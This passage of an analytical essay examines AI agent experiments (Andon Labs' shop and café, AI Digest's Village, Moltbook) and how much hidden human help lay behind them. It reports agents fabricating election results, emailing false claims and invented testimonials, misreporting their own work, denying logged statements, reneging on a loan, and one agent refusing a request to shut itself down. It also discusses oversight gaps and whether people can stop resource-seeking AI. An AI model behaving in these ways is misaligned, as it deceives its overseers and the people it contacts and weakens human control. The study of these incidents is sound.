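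Few people seem to come for the goods. SFGate's reporter found the store empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. The clerk who spoke to *IEEE Spectrum* had seen two customers in the first hour of a shift, and they took free pins and stickers but bought nothing. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no purpose in the store beyond marketing for Andon Labs. The founders give a different reason. Backlund told Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) that AI isn't measured enough, and the company uses what it learns from Luna to improve its tests. The two explanations are compatible, because Andon Labs earns its money by testing AI models and a famous store attracts clients even if it sells little.

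A café in Stockholm, which Andon Labs opened in spring 2026 under an agent called Mona, has similar problems. In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff warned that they would probably explode (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf in view of customers, which they named the "Hall of Shame". The café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. But in November it was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

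The vending machines have the best record. In June 2026, Petersson said that the one at Anthropic had done so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and that he doubted people could do much better. Lichtenberg's article includes no sales figures. Three months later Andon Labs offered outsiders a preview of Pion, the platform on which its agents run the vending machines, the store, the café and several radio stations. A user sets the general direction and can intervene at any level. *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), a Russian news report on the launch, states that the businesses on the platform were still losing money. It gives no separate results for the vending machines, so they may be profitable.

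## July 2025 to 2026: the Village closes its chat and repeats the fundraiser

Andon Labs' businesses involved more people as they grew, while AI Digest reduced human involvement in the Village. In summer 2025 it stopped viewers from writing to the agents, and in spring 2026 it repeated the charity fundraiser with the chat still closed to viewers. The newer agents were far more capable, but they raised $510, about a quarter of what the 2025 agents had raised.

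### When and why the chat closed

By June 2025, viewers were influencing how the agents ran their projects. The agents were planning a live performance of a story they had written, and o3 had put itself in charge. Viewers urged the agents to hold an election. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that o3 announced invented results in its own favour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then checked the votes and found that 9 of 13 were against o3, which gave up the position. The performance eventually drew 23 people to a San Francisco park.

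The next project, a contest to make the most profit from an online merchandise shop, began on 26 June. The following day a viewer called BearSquirrel announced that squirrel-related stocks had dropped and Japanese bears were up, and others invented similar news. In *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, Gemini 2.5 Pro describes drawing a Japanese bear instead of the design it had planned, a neural network blooming like a flower. An editor's note in the post says that AI Digest then closed the chat to people. The staff wanted to see what strategies the agents would choose without advice, and how well they would carry them out.

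AI Digest's accounts differ on when the Village closed its chat to viewers. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, places the closure midway through the merchandise contest, but Binksmith writes that viewers could post from April to August. A staff message in AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) shows that the staff reopened the chat on 16 July, after the contest, for the agents' holiday. This largely reconciles the two accounts. Viewers therefore lost access around the end of June, regained it in mid-July and probably lost it for good in August.

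Binksmith also explains the closure by saying that the agents had become capable enough to act without close guidance, and that with the chat closed, the staff could be confident the agents had devised any strategy themselves. He qualifies the second point with "probably", because the agents read the internet and people sometimes email them suggestions.

The July holiday gives some idea of how useful the viewers' advice was. The agents had worked without it for most of the 20-day contest, and most of their T-shirts were on sale in only one size. Viewers pointed this out within half an hour of the chat reopening. One of them, RadicalWasp, had bought an extra-small shirt that they couldn't wear. Gemini 2.5 Pro could not get past a certain button and had reported this as a critical bug. Another viewer, paleink, worked out that the agent was trying to price its shirts below what the manufacturer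 charged. Claude Opus 4 also needed step-by-step coaching to correct its sizes and prices. In two days, the viewers solved some problems that the agents had missed or misunderstood for weeks, but too late to affect the contest.

### What the agents achieved without viewers' advice

Tekofsky puts the contest's sales at $200. The staff's final results list 44 orders worth $979 and a combined profit of $255, so $200 is closer to the profit than to the sales. Claude Opus 4 won with $126. The agent o3 sold eight items but believed it had sold none.

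People still helped in other ways. The agents could use Binksmith's personal details wherever a website required a human to verify an account. For much of the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro was convinced that software bugs had trapped it, and it published an article titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". It had already emailed the staff's help address but ignored the reply. Two staff members eventually found that it was clicking in the wrong places, and they restarted its computer.

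In September the agents designed an experiment on how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it. They recruited 39 of the 126 participants that AI Digest says they needed. The experiment had no control condition, and the agents discovered afterwards that they had never set up the different versions they meant to compare, so the answers could not show whether personality affected trust. The staff had stepped in to stop the agents from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and ethics approval, but did not fix the design.

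In November each agent wrote a newsletter on the publishing site Substack. The most popular, by Claude Opus 4.5, gained 98 subscribers in a week. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an account of one day during that project, describes the agent answering readers' comments and private messages. So readers could still influence what an agent did, through comments and private messages instead of the group chat.

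Tekofsky calls these later achievements "almost fully autonomous" but adds that Village viewers were often the audience and the customers, as with RadicalWasp's shirt. After the chat closed, viewers could mostly no longer steer the AIs, but they could still spend money on them. The 98 subscribers therefore don't show how many readers Claude Opus 4.5 could have attracted without the Village's following.

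### Three hundred emails and a Christmas thank-you

In spring 2025 the agents struggled to send a single email, so they could do little harm that way. By autumn they could send dozens, and the people who could have corrected them were no longer in the chat.

In October AI Digest asked the agents to reduce global poverty. They built a website where people could check which benefits they might be entitled to, and promoted it to charities. In November they built a daily word puzzle and wrote to games journalists. Tekofsky reports that over two weeks the four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained false claims. They also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person.

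Many of the claims grew out of a rejection by the charity Heifer International, which replied to two of the agents and turned both down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that Heifer had declined the benefits tool but had also "validated" it, which the agents could use as "social proof". Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying it worldwide. Claude Opus 4.1's notes contained both the rejection and the claim of validation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials from teachers for the puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful.

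During the fundraiser, a person had told Claude 3.7 Sonnet that it was writing to an address that did not exist. In autumn, viewers could still watch the agents' screens, but they had no quick way to tell the agents about a mistake. Earlier, a fan had to email Claude 3.7 Sonnet to point out that the publicity it was reporting had never happened. An open chat might have stopped some of the false claims, but not necessarily the emails, which viewers might have found entertaining.

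Truthful messages also caused trouble. For Christmas 2025 the staff told the agents to do random acts of kindness, and many of them emailed thanks to strangers, including Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs what happened from the Village's public logs. Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Over several short sessions it filled in the recipient, the subject and six paragraphs of gratitude, then checked that the email had been sent. Pike responded on social media that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry.

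The email appears to have been accurate and well written, so better models would not have prevented the complaint. Willison objected that AI Digest let agents write to uninvolved people "without any human review". Binksmith replied that the staff had since told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, and that the staff should probably have done so during the poverty project. He thought the emails had probably wasted little of anyone's time. He may be right about each recipient, but Pike and the charities had not agreed to take part in an experiment, unlike the viewers who had corrected the agents for fun.

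### Approval before first contact

By spring 2026 AI Digest had replaced the ban with an approval procedure. Before contacting a person or posting on a website meant for people, an agent must submit the recipient and the text to the staff, who approve the message only if it should provide substantial value to the person who receives it. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote to them first or to contact AIs outside the Village.

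The procedure depends on the agents' cooperation. When the staff refuse a request, the software instructs the agent not to send the message, but the agent can still send it. Willison came to accept that such instructions were necessary, because an agent with an ordinary computer could register a new email account elsewhere.

Binksmith writes that in a 20-hour week the staff typically send the group of more than 15 agents a goal and then one to four steering messages. They also step in to fix technical faults or explain something they forgot to put in the instructions, and sometimes when the agents have wandered far from the goal.

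Even a few messages can have a lot of influence. In May 2026 the agents had a week to run their own YouTube channels and began by uploading videos in bulk. AI Digest's *Run your own Youtube channel!* (2026) reports that Tekofsky told them in a single message that this was the opposite of what the goal was about. They stopped, and some spent the rest of the week reviewing each other's videos scene by scene. Binksmith's figure also seems to count only chat messages, not the staff's decisions on outreach requests. The staff now steer the agents less than in 2025, but they can veto first contact with people, a power they did not use then.

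### The second fundraiser

For the Village's first anniversary in April 2026, the agents raised money for Doctors Without Borders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the agents had chosen the cause together. The main fundraisers were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 joined near the end. Donors paid through Every.org, so the agents never handled the money.

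The agents produced far more than their predecessors, but donations grew slowly. A summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 in AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* lists 29 campaign pages, two YouTube videos, a trivia game, a memory game about medical supplies and a poem that would unlock at $500.

| Date in 2026 | Total raised | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | $115 | 3 |
| 10 April | $235 | 6 |
| 14 April | $300 | not given |
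| Late April | $510 | 17 |

The figure for 7 April comes from a forum update by Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), and the figure for 10 April comes from *FINAL COUNTDOWN*, a post by the same agent on the programmers' site DEV (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026). The agents had meant to stop on 10 April, and they celebrated because they believed that the 2025 fundraiser had raised only $232, a number they had found on one agent's page. On 14 April Binksmith told them that the real total was $1,984, more than eight times the figure they had aimed at for much of the campaign.

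The next day Tekofsky urged the agents to do more than post links and to use all their creativity, and much of the inventive work followed. Donations came in at about the same pace as before, with $300 in roughly the first two weeks and $210 in the ten days or so after Binksmith's correction. The higher target and extra projects made no visible difference to that pace, although the agents might otherwise have stopped at $235.

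### Why the total fell

The second total was 74% lower than the first. Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to lower public interest, since viewers had given most of the money in 2025. She thinks interest fell partly because the chat was closed, so viewers could no longer interact with the agents and help them. She also thinks an AI-run fundraiser had become less novel now that people use agents at work. She rejects the idea that the older models were better fundraisers.

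This explanation is plausible, but the two fundraisers differed in many other ways.

| What changed | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven, from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Newer and much more capable |
| Number of agents | Four at a time | Four main fundraisers, later six |
| Chat | Open to viewers | Agents only |
| Audience | Viewers who could talk to the agents | Fewer people following |
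| Novelty | The Village's first project | Agents already common at work |
| Appeals | Mostly to people | Mostly to other AIs |
| First contact with people | No known approval step | Staff approval |
| Charity | Helen Keller International and Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Target | $7,000 | More than $232, then more than $2,000 |

The number of agents involved is uncertain. *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders*, an early post by gemini-3-1-pro, puts the number at 12, but many of the others spent most of April playing a role-playing game.

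The newer models should have raised the total, and most of the other changes probably lowered it. If so, the 74% fall understates how much the other changes lowered it together. The results don't show how much each change contributed, because AI Digest made all the changes at once and ran each fundraiser only once.

Closing the chat removed both the viewers' hints and a reason to watch. To separate the two effects, AI Digest could run two fundraisers at once, each with an equally active chat on its website, and let the agents read only one of the chats. Even then, viewers of the other fundraiser might lose interest once they noticed that the agents weren't reading their messages.

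The size of the gifts suggests that the viewers' involvement may have mattered more than their advice. In 2025 the two donation pages had 26 supporters, who gave $76 on average. In 2026, 17 donors gave an average of $30. At the 2025 average, those 17 would have given about $1,300, so smaller gifts explain more of the fall in the total than the loss of donors does. Better advice might help an agent find more donors, but it seems less likely to more than double the average gift. People who felt attached to the agents might well give more. With so few donors, though, one or two generous people in 2025 could also explain the difference.

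### Advice without a chat

A supporter called Minuteandone still gave the agents hints, presumably through comments or email. GPT-5.4 had assumed that it couldn't open a YouTube channel until Minuteandone told it otherwise. Minuteandone also reported broken links in video descriptions, suggested a game and objected that a thank-you letter generator was misleading because the letters were neither personal nor from the agents. AI Digest compares this supporter to a one-person quality-assurance department. Yet the post that counts 12 agents describes them as working "entirely on our own".

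Some of the advice may have done harm. On 10 April Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on what it called great advice from Minuteandone: "Tell your human to donate to MSF." The agents took up this suggestion for talking to other AIs. In *WE DID IT! $232 Benchmark Crushed*, gemini-3-1-pro asks "fellow agents" to keep telling their humans to donate. Such an appeal works only if an AI reads the post and passes it on to an owner who is willing to pay.

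The agents had just spent a week talking with AIs outside the Village, so Minuteandone did not start the habit. Tekofsky writes in the project's newsletter that the agents simply carried on, in an article subtitled "It helps if your donors are human" (AI Village, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 or its successor joined ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments (99.9%). On Twitter, where people might have seen the campaign, GPT-5.4 had barely ten followers, compared with hundreds for the agents of 2025.

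The contact rules may have encouraged this misdirected effort. Agents had to ask before approaching people but could write to AIs as often as they liked. *$320 Raised for MSF!* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026) describes a strict rule against unsolicited outreach to humans. When the staff introduced the request tool on 14 April, a bug lost that day's requests, and approvals were slow afterwards. The rule protected people like Pike from unwanted messages, but it probably reduced donations to the charity.

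The second fundraiser is therefore a poor test of how agents perform without human advice, but it is better evidence that producing more material does not by itself bring in money. The agents of 2026 could build a website, a game and a video in days, but still too few people paid attention. Binksmith estimates that the Village's computing and infrastructure cost about $10,000 a month in 2026, nearly 20 times what the campaign raised, although this also paid for the agents that were playing the game.

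### A loan of play money

In August 2026 a Village agent obtained a much larger sum, but in play money. AI Digest had given each agent its own task, and Claude Opus 4.6 had to collect as much "mana" (Ṁ) as it could on Manifold, a website where people bet this currency on future events. It began with Ṁ500. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a profile written by another Claude model, records that it then accepted a loan of Ṁ5,000. The offer came through Claude Opus 4.5, which was corresponding with people on Substack. According to the title of a post by Opus 4.6, listed in AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers*, it also "bet it all on tennis".

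In *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, Village viewer floomf2653 pieced together the rest from the public recordings. Claude Opus 4.6 had bet on the tennis player Sinner after imagining that he had won two Grand Slam tournaments. On 5 August it promised to repay the loan. The next morning it realised that payment was due the following day and that its money was tied up in bets it could not easily sell. It considered selling the Sinner bets at a loss.

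That afternoon someone got into its account, using a login token it had left in a publicly readable file, and took Ṁ1,765. The thief, who apparently wanted to expose the weakness, later returned the money. Shortly after the theft, a person asked Claude Opus 4.5 to pass on a request that the borrower send all its mana to the lender, an account called Bayesian. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to act on a relayed message, which was reasonable so soon after a theft.

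More people then wrote directly to Claude Opus 4.6. Many of them had bet on whether it would repay the loan. One sent Ṁ5,000 and asked it to put the money toward repayment. Dozens of others sent Ṁ10, the minimum for sending a message on Manifold. GLM-5.2, an agent assigned to look after the others' well-being, described the messages as a coordinated pressure campaign. Half an hour later, Claude Opus 4.6 changed a line in its notes from "IGNORE ALL SPAM" to "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". On 7 August it declared that it would not repay even if someone gave it the full amount. It also bet against its own repayment.

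In floomf2653's view, GLM-5.2's description led Claude Opus 4.6 to see repayment as giving in to coercion rather than as a matter of honesty. The timing and the edited note support this. Claude Opus 4.6's own explanation was simpler: repaying would contradict its goal of collecting mana. But it had the same goal when it promised to repay, so the goal alone doesn't explain the change. By 7 August the bets had also left it short of cash, and repayment would have taken most of what it had. The losses gave it a motive to find the lender unreasonable, even without encouragement from GLM-5.2.

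Claude Opus 4.6 had sent Bayesian Ṁ100 before it took a firmer position. Claude finished with Ṁ44.25 in cash and about 45 unresolved bets, although people had lent or sent it more than Ṁ10,000. Almost all of its betting money came from people who knew it was an AI, and many of them were watching its reasoning as they wrote to it.

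## What the published records contain and what they leave out

AI Digest publishes nearly everything its agents write and do, so others can check its account of events. A viewer could reconstruct the Manifold loan from this material, including an edited line in Claude Opus 4.6's notes. Anthropic was open about the people behind its shop but published only its own account, so nobody outside Anthropic and Andon Labs could reconstruct what happened with the tungsten cubes.

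### What AI Digest publishes

The Village website has a running timeline that summarizes each project, and readers can replay any moment. In June 2026 AI Digest also released a dataset, updated about once a week, that it describes as a nearly complete export of its database. The dataset holds about 123,000 chat messages, 165,000 notes that agents wrote for their own later use, and 1.14 million computer turns. A turn is a single action, such as a click, stored with the text the model wrote, the computer's response and, in most cases, a screenshot.

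Messages from people have their own label in the records, so a reader can separate them from the agents' messages. A dated list shows changes to the prompts, tools, memory and models. If the agents suddenly stopped emailing strangers, for example, a reader could check whether the staff had just changed their instructions.

AI Digest reviews each request for access by hand. Users must agree not to train AI systems on the data without permission and not to try to identify anyone in it.

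### Counting the human messages in the 2025 fundraiser

A researcher could measure how much people steered the fundraiser by first selecting the human messages sent between the goal's start and end times. The records list each message's speaker, which should be enough to separate the few staff members from the viewers. The next step would be to read every message in context, decide what kind of help it was, and use the computer turns to see what the agent did next. Four episodes from spring 2025 show why it matters to check what the agent did.

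| Message | Kind of help | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A viewer suggests making a profile picture with ChatGPT | Steering | Whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already planning to do so |
| A person points out that an email address does not exist | Rescue | How long the agent had been looking for a technical fault, and whether it stopped |
| A viewer offers to match donations | Audience money | Whether the money reached the donation page |
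| A viewer asks o1 to play Wordle | Steering, away from the goal | How many minutes o1 spent on the game |

A plain count would weight these four messages equally, although one may have saved hours and another wasted time. Classifying messages also takes judgement, so the classification would be more convincing if two people did it separately and compared their results.

AI Digest's timeline summary of the fundraiser mentions "countless frustrated human interventions" over email, but no published study appears to have counted them. Tekofsky's *The AI Village in Numbers* counted words and messages for the 12 agents of the first 24 weeks and measured how cheerful they sounded, but did not count the messages from people. The posts that AI Digest had listed by late November 2026 include nothing on the subject either, though it was offering grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for work on the data.

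The existing accounts of the fundraiser are a poor substitute for a count of human interventions because they depend on automatic summaries. A language model wrote the timeline entry, and AI Digest says one reason for errors is that the model could not see inside the computer sessions. The entry ends with praise for the "autonomous agents", although it has just mentioned many interventions. Tekofsky's recap also began with automatic summaries, since there were 60 hours of footage from four screens and a chat.

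A count of chat messages would also miss some of the help. The decision to replace GPT-4o is in the list of changes, donations are recorded on JustGiving, and emails to an agent are visible only if the agent opened them on screen.

The dataset itself leaves out three things that would be useful:

- **Viewer accounts.** Without them, a researcher can't reliably tell whether two names belong to one person or whether somebody who gave advice also gave money. The ban on identifying people also limits attempts to match viewers with donors. The share of the $1,984 that came from the audience may therefore never be known exactly.
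- **Exact prompts.** AI Digest holds back the full text sent to the models, though it may share this with vetted researchers. A viewer's message could influence an agent only if it was in the agent's prompt, and the chat log alone doesn't prove that it was.
- **The scaffold's code.** AI Digest has not published the software that runs the agents, so outsiders can't rerun the fundraiser under the same conditions with the chat closed.

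The missing prompts can also hide set-up help. Binksmith reproduces some extra instructions that only Gemini agents receive, including one to look up an element's position before every click. Someone comparing how accurately the models click would need to know about that instruction. Readers can't check the dataset for any similar instructions that Binksmith didn't reproduce.

AI Digest also removes passwords and covers some screenshots that contain personal information. These omissions protect people and probably matter little for measuring human help.

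### What Anthropic published about the shop

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) survey experiments like these two in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. In such experiments, agents attempt long tasks in realistic conditions and researchers study a few runs closely. They allow people to step in when something unrelated to the tested ability blocks the agent, but warn that a headline result can overstate the agent's autonomy unless evaluators document the help carefully. They recommend recording interventions, releasing logs and reporting costs. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, a summary on their website AI as Normal Technology, adds that evaluators should specify what kind of intervention they allow and how much.

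Anthropic's first report on the shop meets little of this standard. Anthropic explains what Andon Labs did, prints part of the instructions, shows the shop's net value on a chart and describes selected episodes. It does not give the hours of human labour, the number of interventions or the full logs. The chart shows when the shop lost money, but a reader can't use it to work out what each sale or hour of restocking contributed.

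In its December 2025 report on the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic measured the change in the agents' discounts, refunds and store credits, but described the human contribution only as "a great deal".

There may be good reasons not to publish the logs. The conversations took place on Anthropic's internal Slack, and employees who were joking with colleagues might not want strangers to read them. Hours of labour are less sensitive, and Andon Labs probably recorded them, because Claudius was supposed to pay for physical work by the hour.

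A useful account of human help can be short. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. They report one avoidable intervention, made after the agent forgot where some login details were stored. The test cost about $1,000. Building the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had finished its review.

Outside reporters filled some of the gaps in Anthropic's account. The most detailed article, by Lewis-Kraus, appeared in The New Yorker in February 2026. It is the source for the 17% one-day loss, the complaint about a real Andon Labs employee and the detail that staff saw messages to wholesalers first. Lewis-Kraus also saw the shop in person, so the article is a rare independent check on what Claudius stocked, which in May 2025 included Japanese cider and an ageing bag of potatoes.

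The article did not give the hours of human help, a count of interventions or logs either. It also contradicts Anthropic on whether Claudius sent money to the imaginary Venmo account or told customers to do so. Anyone with the messages could quickly check which version is right.

### Why an agent's own account is not enough

AI Digest advises against relying on an agent's own description of its work in place of logs. It warns researchers that "Agents misreport" and recommends checking whatever an agent says about its work against the screenshots.

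The agents made many unsupported claims about their own work. Tekofsky found that Claude Opus 4.1 reported winning at mahjong when it had not matched a single pair of tiles. In a project where the agents tested their own abilities, Claude 3.7 Sonnet announced a working controller for wheeled robots but had never tried it. In the same project, according to Tekofsky's review of 2025, Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 tests when it had done only a fraction of them.

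Some false reports begin as placeholders for missing information. When o3 could not find something, it often made up a plausible substitute. Tekofsky suspects that when the agent's notes were condensed, they no longer showed that the information was invented, so o3 later treated it as fact. An agent that repeats such a claim is wrong but does not intend to deceive anyone.

AI Digest also looked for signs of deliberate deception. At first it had not noticed any cases in which an agent wrote that it intended to lie and then did so. It later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' written reasoning and, Tekofsky reports, found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate something and then did so. For example, agents gave fake web addresses or reported actions they had never taken.

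The 64 cases show that agents sometimes fabricate knowingly, but not how often agents are wrong. They make up about one in 1,700 of the 109,000 summaries, most of which probably had nothing to do with a report to anyone. The review also counted only stated intentions, and a summary can leave out a sentence that the full reasoning contained. A search for intentions would have missed the false claims in the 300 emails of autumn 2025, because the agents stated no intent to deceive.

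Agents also do not reliably correct each other. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, describes a game in which some agents were secretly saboteurs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in the chat that it was one of them, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the logs showing when the message was sent, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept denying it, and by the end of the day the others had begun to doubt the logs. The agent that first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

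Records can easily omit human help in this way. During the same game, a technical failure disabled one agent and the others voted it out. A staff member explained that the failure was real, but one agent still wrote in its notes that its colleague had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Anyone who relied on those notes would get the cause wrong and not learn that a person had explained it.

During the 2026 fundraiser, Binksmith told the agents that they had badly underestimated the previous year's total. gemini-3-1-pro published the correct figure in *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, but wrote only that the mistake "was recently brought to our attention", so readers could not tell that the correction came from the staff.

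Even a complete log needs careful reading. The Village agents once spent a day searching for a document they had imagined, and when people told them it did not exist, they suspected deception. Kozobarich points out that their logs proved they had searched, but not that the document existed. The best evidence for the $1,984 is therefore the total on JustGiving, which does not depend on what the agents wrote.

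### Moltbook and the people behind its agents

Moltbook, a much larger experiment, became famous without reliable records of who had written what. It was a discussion site modelled on Reddit that opened on 28 January 2026 exclusively for AI agents. Within days, agents there seemed to have founded a religion about crustaceans, published manifestos against humanity and started to invent a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

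The site claimed 1.5 million agents. According to Roytburg (2026), the security company Wiz found the site's database unprotected and counted only about 17,000 people behind the agents, or 88 agents per person. The count shows that far fewer people were involved than the number of accounts suggested. Roytburg concludes that the vast majority of the agents were not autonomous at all, but that doesn't follow from the count, because a person can start 88 agents and then leave them alone.

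The security flaws did more damage to the site's claims. Gal Nagli of Wiz could edit any post, and told Fortune (2026) that no one could verify whether an agent or a person posing as one had written it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* reports that the database exposed about 1.5 million login tokens, each of which let its holder act as an agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most popular screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

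In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to estimate how often people had intervened. Moltbook's agents ran on software called OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. A person can tell an agent to post at any time, so human prompting should make the gaps between posts less regular. Li measured this irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by their average.

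Li divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap, and counts a ratio below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a ratio above 1 as a sign of human prompting. If an agent's posts are 4, 4, 4.5 and 3.5 hours apart, the average gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.35 hours, so the ratio is 0.09. If the gaps are 0.2, 0.3, 9 and 0.5 hours, the average is 2.5 hours and the standard deviation is about 3.75 hours, so the ratio is 1.5.

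Of the 7,807 agents with enough posts to measure, 26.5% looked autonomous, 36.8% looked prompted by people, and 36.7% fell in between. Li also traced six viral phenomena to the accounts that started them. Three of these accounts had irregular timing, one was mixed, and two had posted too little to classify. In the summary, Li calls the viral stories "overwhelmingly human-driven", but three cases out of six are too few to support that.

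The timing of posts is also indirect evidence. An agent may post irregularly because its computer keeps crashing, and a person can write a script that posts at regular intervals. Four accounts produced 32% of all comments on the site, apparently in a coordinated operation, so automatic posting doesn't rule out a person in charge.

The site went offline for about 44 hours after the security breach, and owners then had to log their agents back in. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This is good evidence that agents with irregular timing had more attentive owners, but it does not show that those owners dictated the posts.

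Li argues that many agents on Moltbook really were reading and answering each other, so it was not simply people pretending to be machines. Li estimates that the influence of a human prompt halves with every 0.65 levels of replies, which would leave about 12% after two levels. But 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post, so most conversations ended before they could move far from what started them.

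The uncertainty about Moltbook will probably remain. AI Digest labelled human messages in the Village as they arrived, whereas Li had to infer human involvement on Moltbook afterwards from the times of the posts. Those times can suggest how common human prompting was, but they can't establish who wrote a particular manifesto.

### Help that disappears in the retelling

Readers of later accounts learn about disclosed human help only if those accounts repeat it. Landymore's *Vending Machine Run by Claude More of a Disaster Than Previously Known* retells the New Yorker article and mentions that Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop. But Landymore writes that Claude could "even contact outside distributors" and omits that Claude's messages went to those same staff first, which Lewis-Kraus had reported. Landymore also omits that Andon Labs was itself the wholesaler, which Anthropic had disclosed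 months earlier.

Kapoor and colleagues also simplify the human role in their survey's table of experiments, listing it as "Setup-only" for the Village and "Monitoring" for the shop. The first label describes the Village's later practice better than the 2025 fundraiser, when viewers advised the agents every day. The second leaves out the people who bought and shelved the goods. Tekofsky, who wrote AI Digest's account of the fundraiser, co-authored the survey, so the omissions can't be due to ignorance; a label of one or two words is too short to include these details.

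Eight months after Wiz's findings, *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) still described Moltbook's account holders as autonomous AI agents and used their posts to compare AI gossip with human gossip. If people prompted many of those posts, the paper partly compares people with other people.

The table below covers the fundraiser and the shop in spring 2025. "Disclosed" means the people running the project described the help at the time or in their first public account. "Disclosed late" means the help emerged after a simpler story had spread, or only through outsiders. "Unknown" means the available sources don't establish whether people gave this kind of help. Even where help was disclosed, the amount is usually unknown.

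| Kind of help | Truth Terminal | Moltbook | Fundraiser | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Disclosed | Disclosed, but the number of owners came out late | Disclosed, except exact prompts and code | Disclosed, with part of the instructions |
| Steering | Disclosed late: Ayrey chose between continuations | Disclosed late: outsiders inferred it from timing | Disclosed: visible in the chat | Disclosed: examples only |
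| Hands | Disclosed late: Ayrey controlled the wallet | Unknown: people could post as agents | Unknown: no reported example | Disclosed, without the hours |
| Audience money | Disclosed | Unknown | Disclosed, without the exact share | Disclosed: the customers were Anthropic's staff |
| Approval | Disclosed, but accounts of its extent conflict | Unknown | Unknown: no reported approval step | Disclosed late: staff saw messages to wholesalers first |
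| Rescue | Disclosed late: Ayrey deleted two posts | Unknown | Disclosed: examples only | Disclosed: examples only |

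## Whether dependence on people limits the danger

Neither experiment tested a dangerous agent, but in its first report on the shop, Anthropic warned that criminals could use money-making agents to finance their activities, and that in the longer term more intelligent AIs "may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight". If such an AI needed human help as much as Claudius did, people might be able to stop it by refusing.

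People disagree about how reassuring the agents' need for human help is. It may limit the danger, because people can withhold help. But the need may be temporary, because better agents need less help, or it may be a weak barrier, because help is easy to get.

### People can refuse

Claudius's quarrel with Andon Labs is the best evidence that people can limit an AI agent by refusing to help it. Claudius threatened to find someone else to restock the shop but could not, because it could reach nobody outside the experiment. The fundraising agents could ask for money but not take it. A year later, with fewer people watching, far more capable agents raised only $510.

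The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a similar argument about AI in general. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, debate when AI systems could maintain themselves and expand even if every human died, which Cotra calls "self-sufficient AI". Lee thinks it is far off because machines need people in so many places. If a mine in Chile can automate 99% of its work, someone still has to be there for the other 1%. Much of the necessary knowledge is also unwritten. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra is far less confident that this dependence on people will last, but she guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of them.

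This is a good reason to think present-day AI could not survive without humanity, but a much weaker reason to expect people to block a particular harmful plan, which might need only a handful of helpers. Everyone else would keep running mines and power stations for their own reasons, and those power stations would supply data centres as well as hospitals.

In the experiments, people also seldom used their power to refuse. Andon Labs was the shop's only supplier, yet it filled even the order for metal cubes. Luna, the agent that manages Andon Market, had a payment card and could search Yelp for painters, so it could have called another if one had refused. Refusal works when one party controls something the agent can't get elsewhere, or when nearly everyone who could help refuses. The office shop met the first condition only because Andon Labs designed it that way.

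People can also stop an agent without its agreement, as long as they control the computers it runs on. Lichtenberg reports that during Fortune's trial of the purchasing agent Vendo, a staff member asked it to terminate itself and hand control back to a human. Vendo refused, which gave pause to Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, the company that ran the agent. But the journalists had been trying to trick Vendo, so it had good reason to distrust a drastic request from one of them. Andon Labs could presumably have switched it off anyway.

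### Better agents need less help

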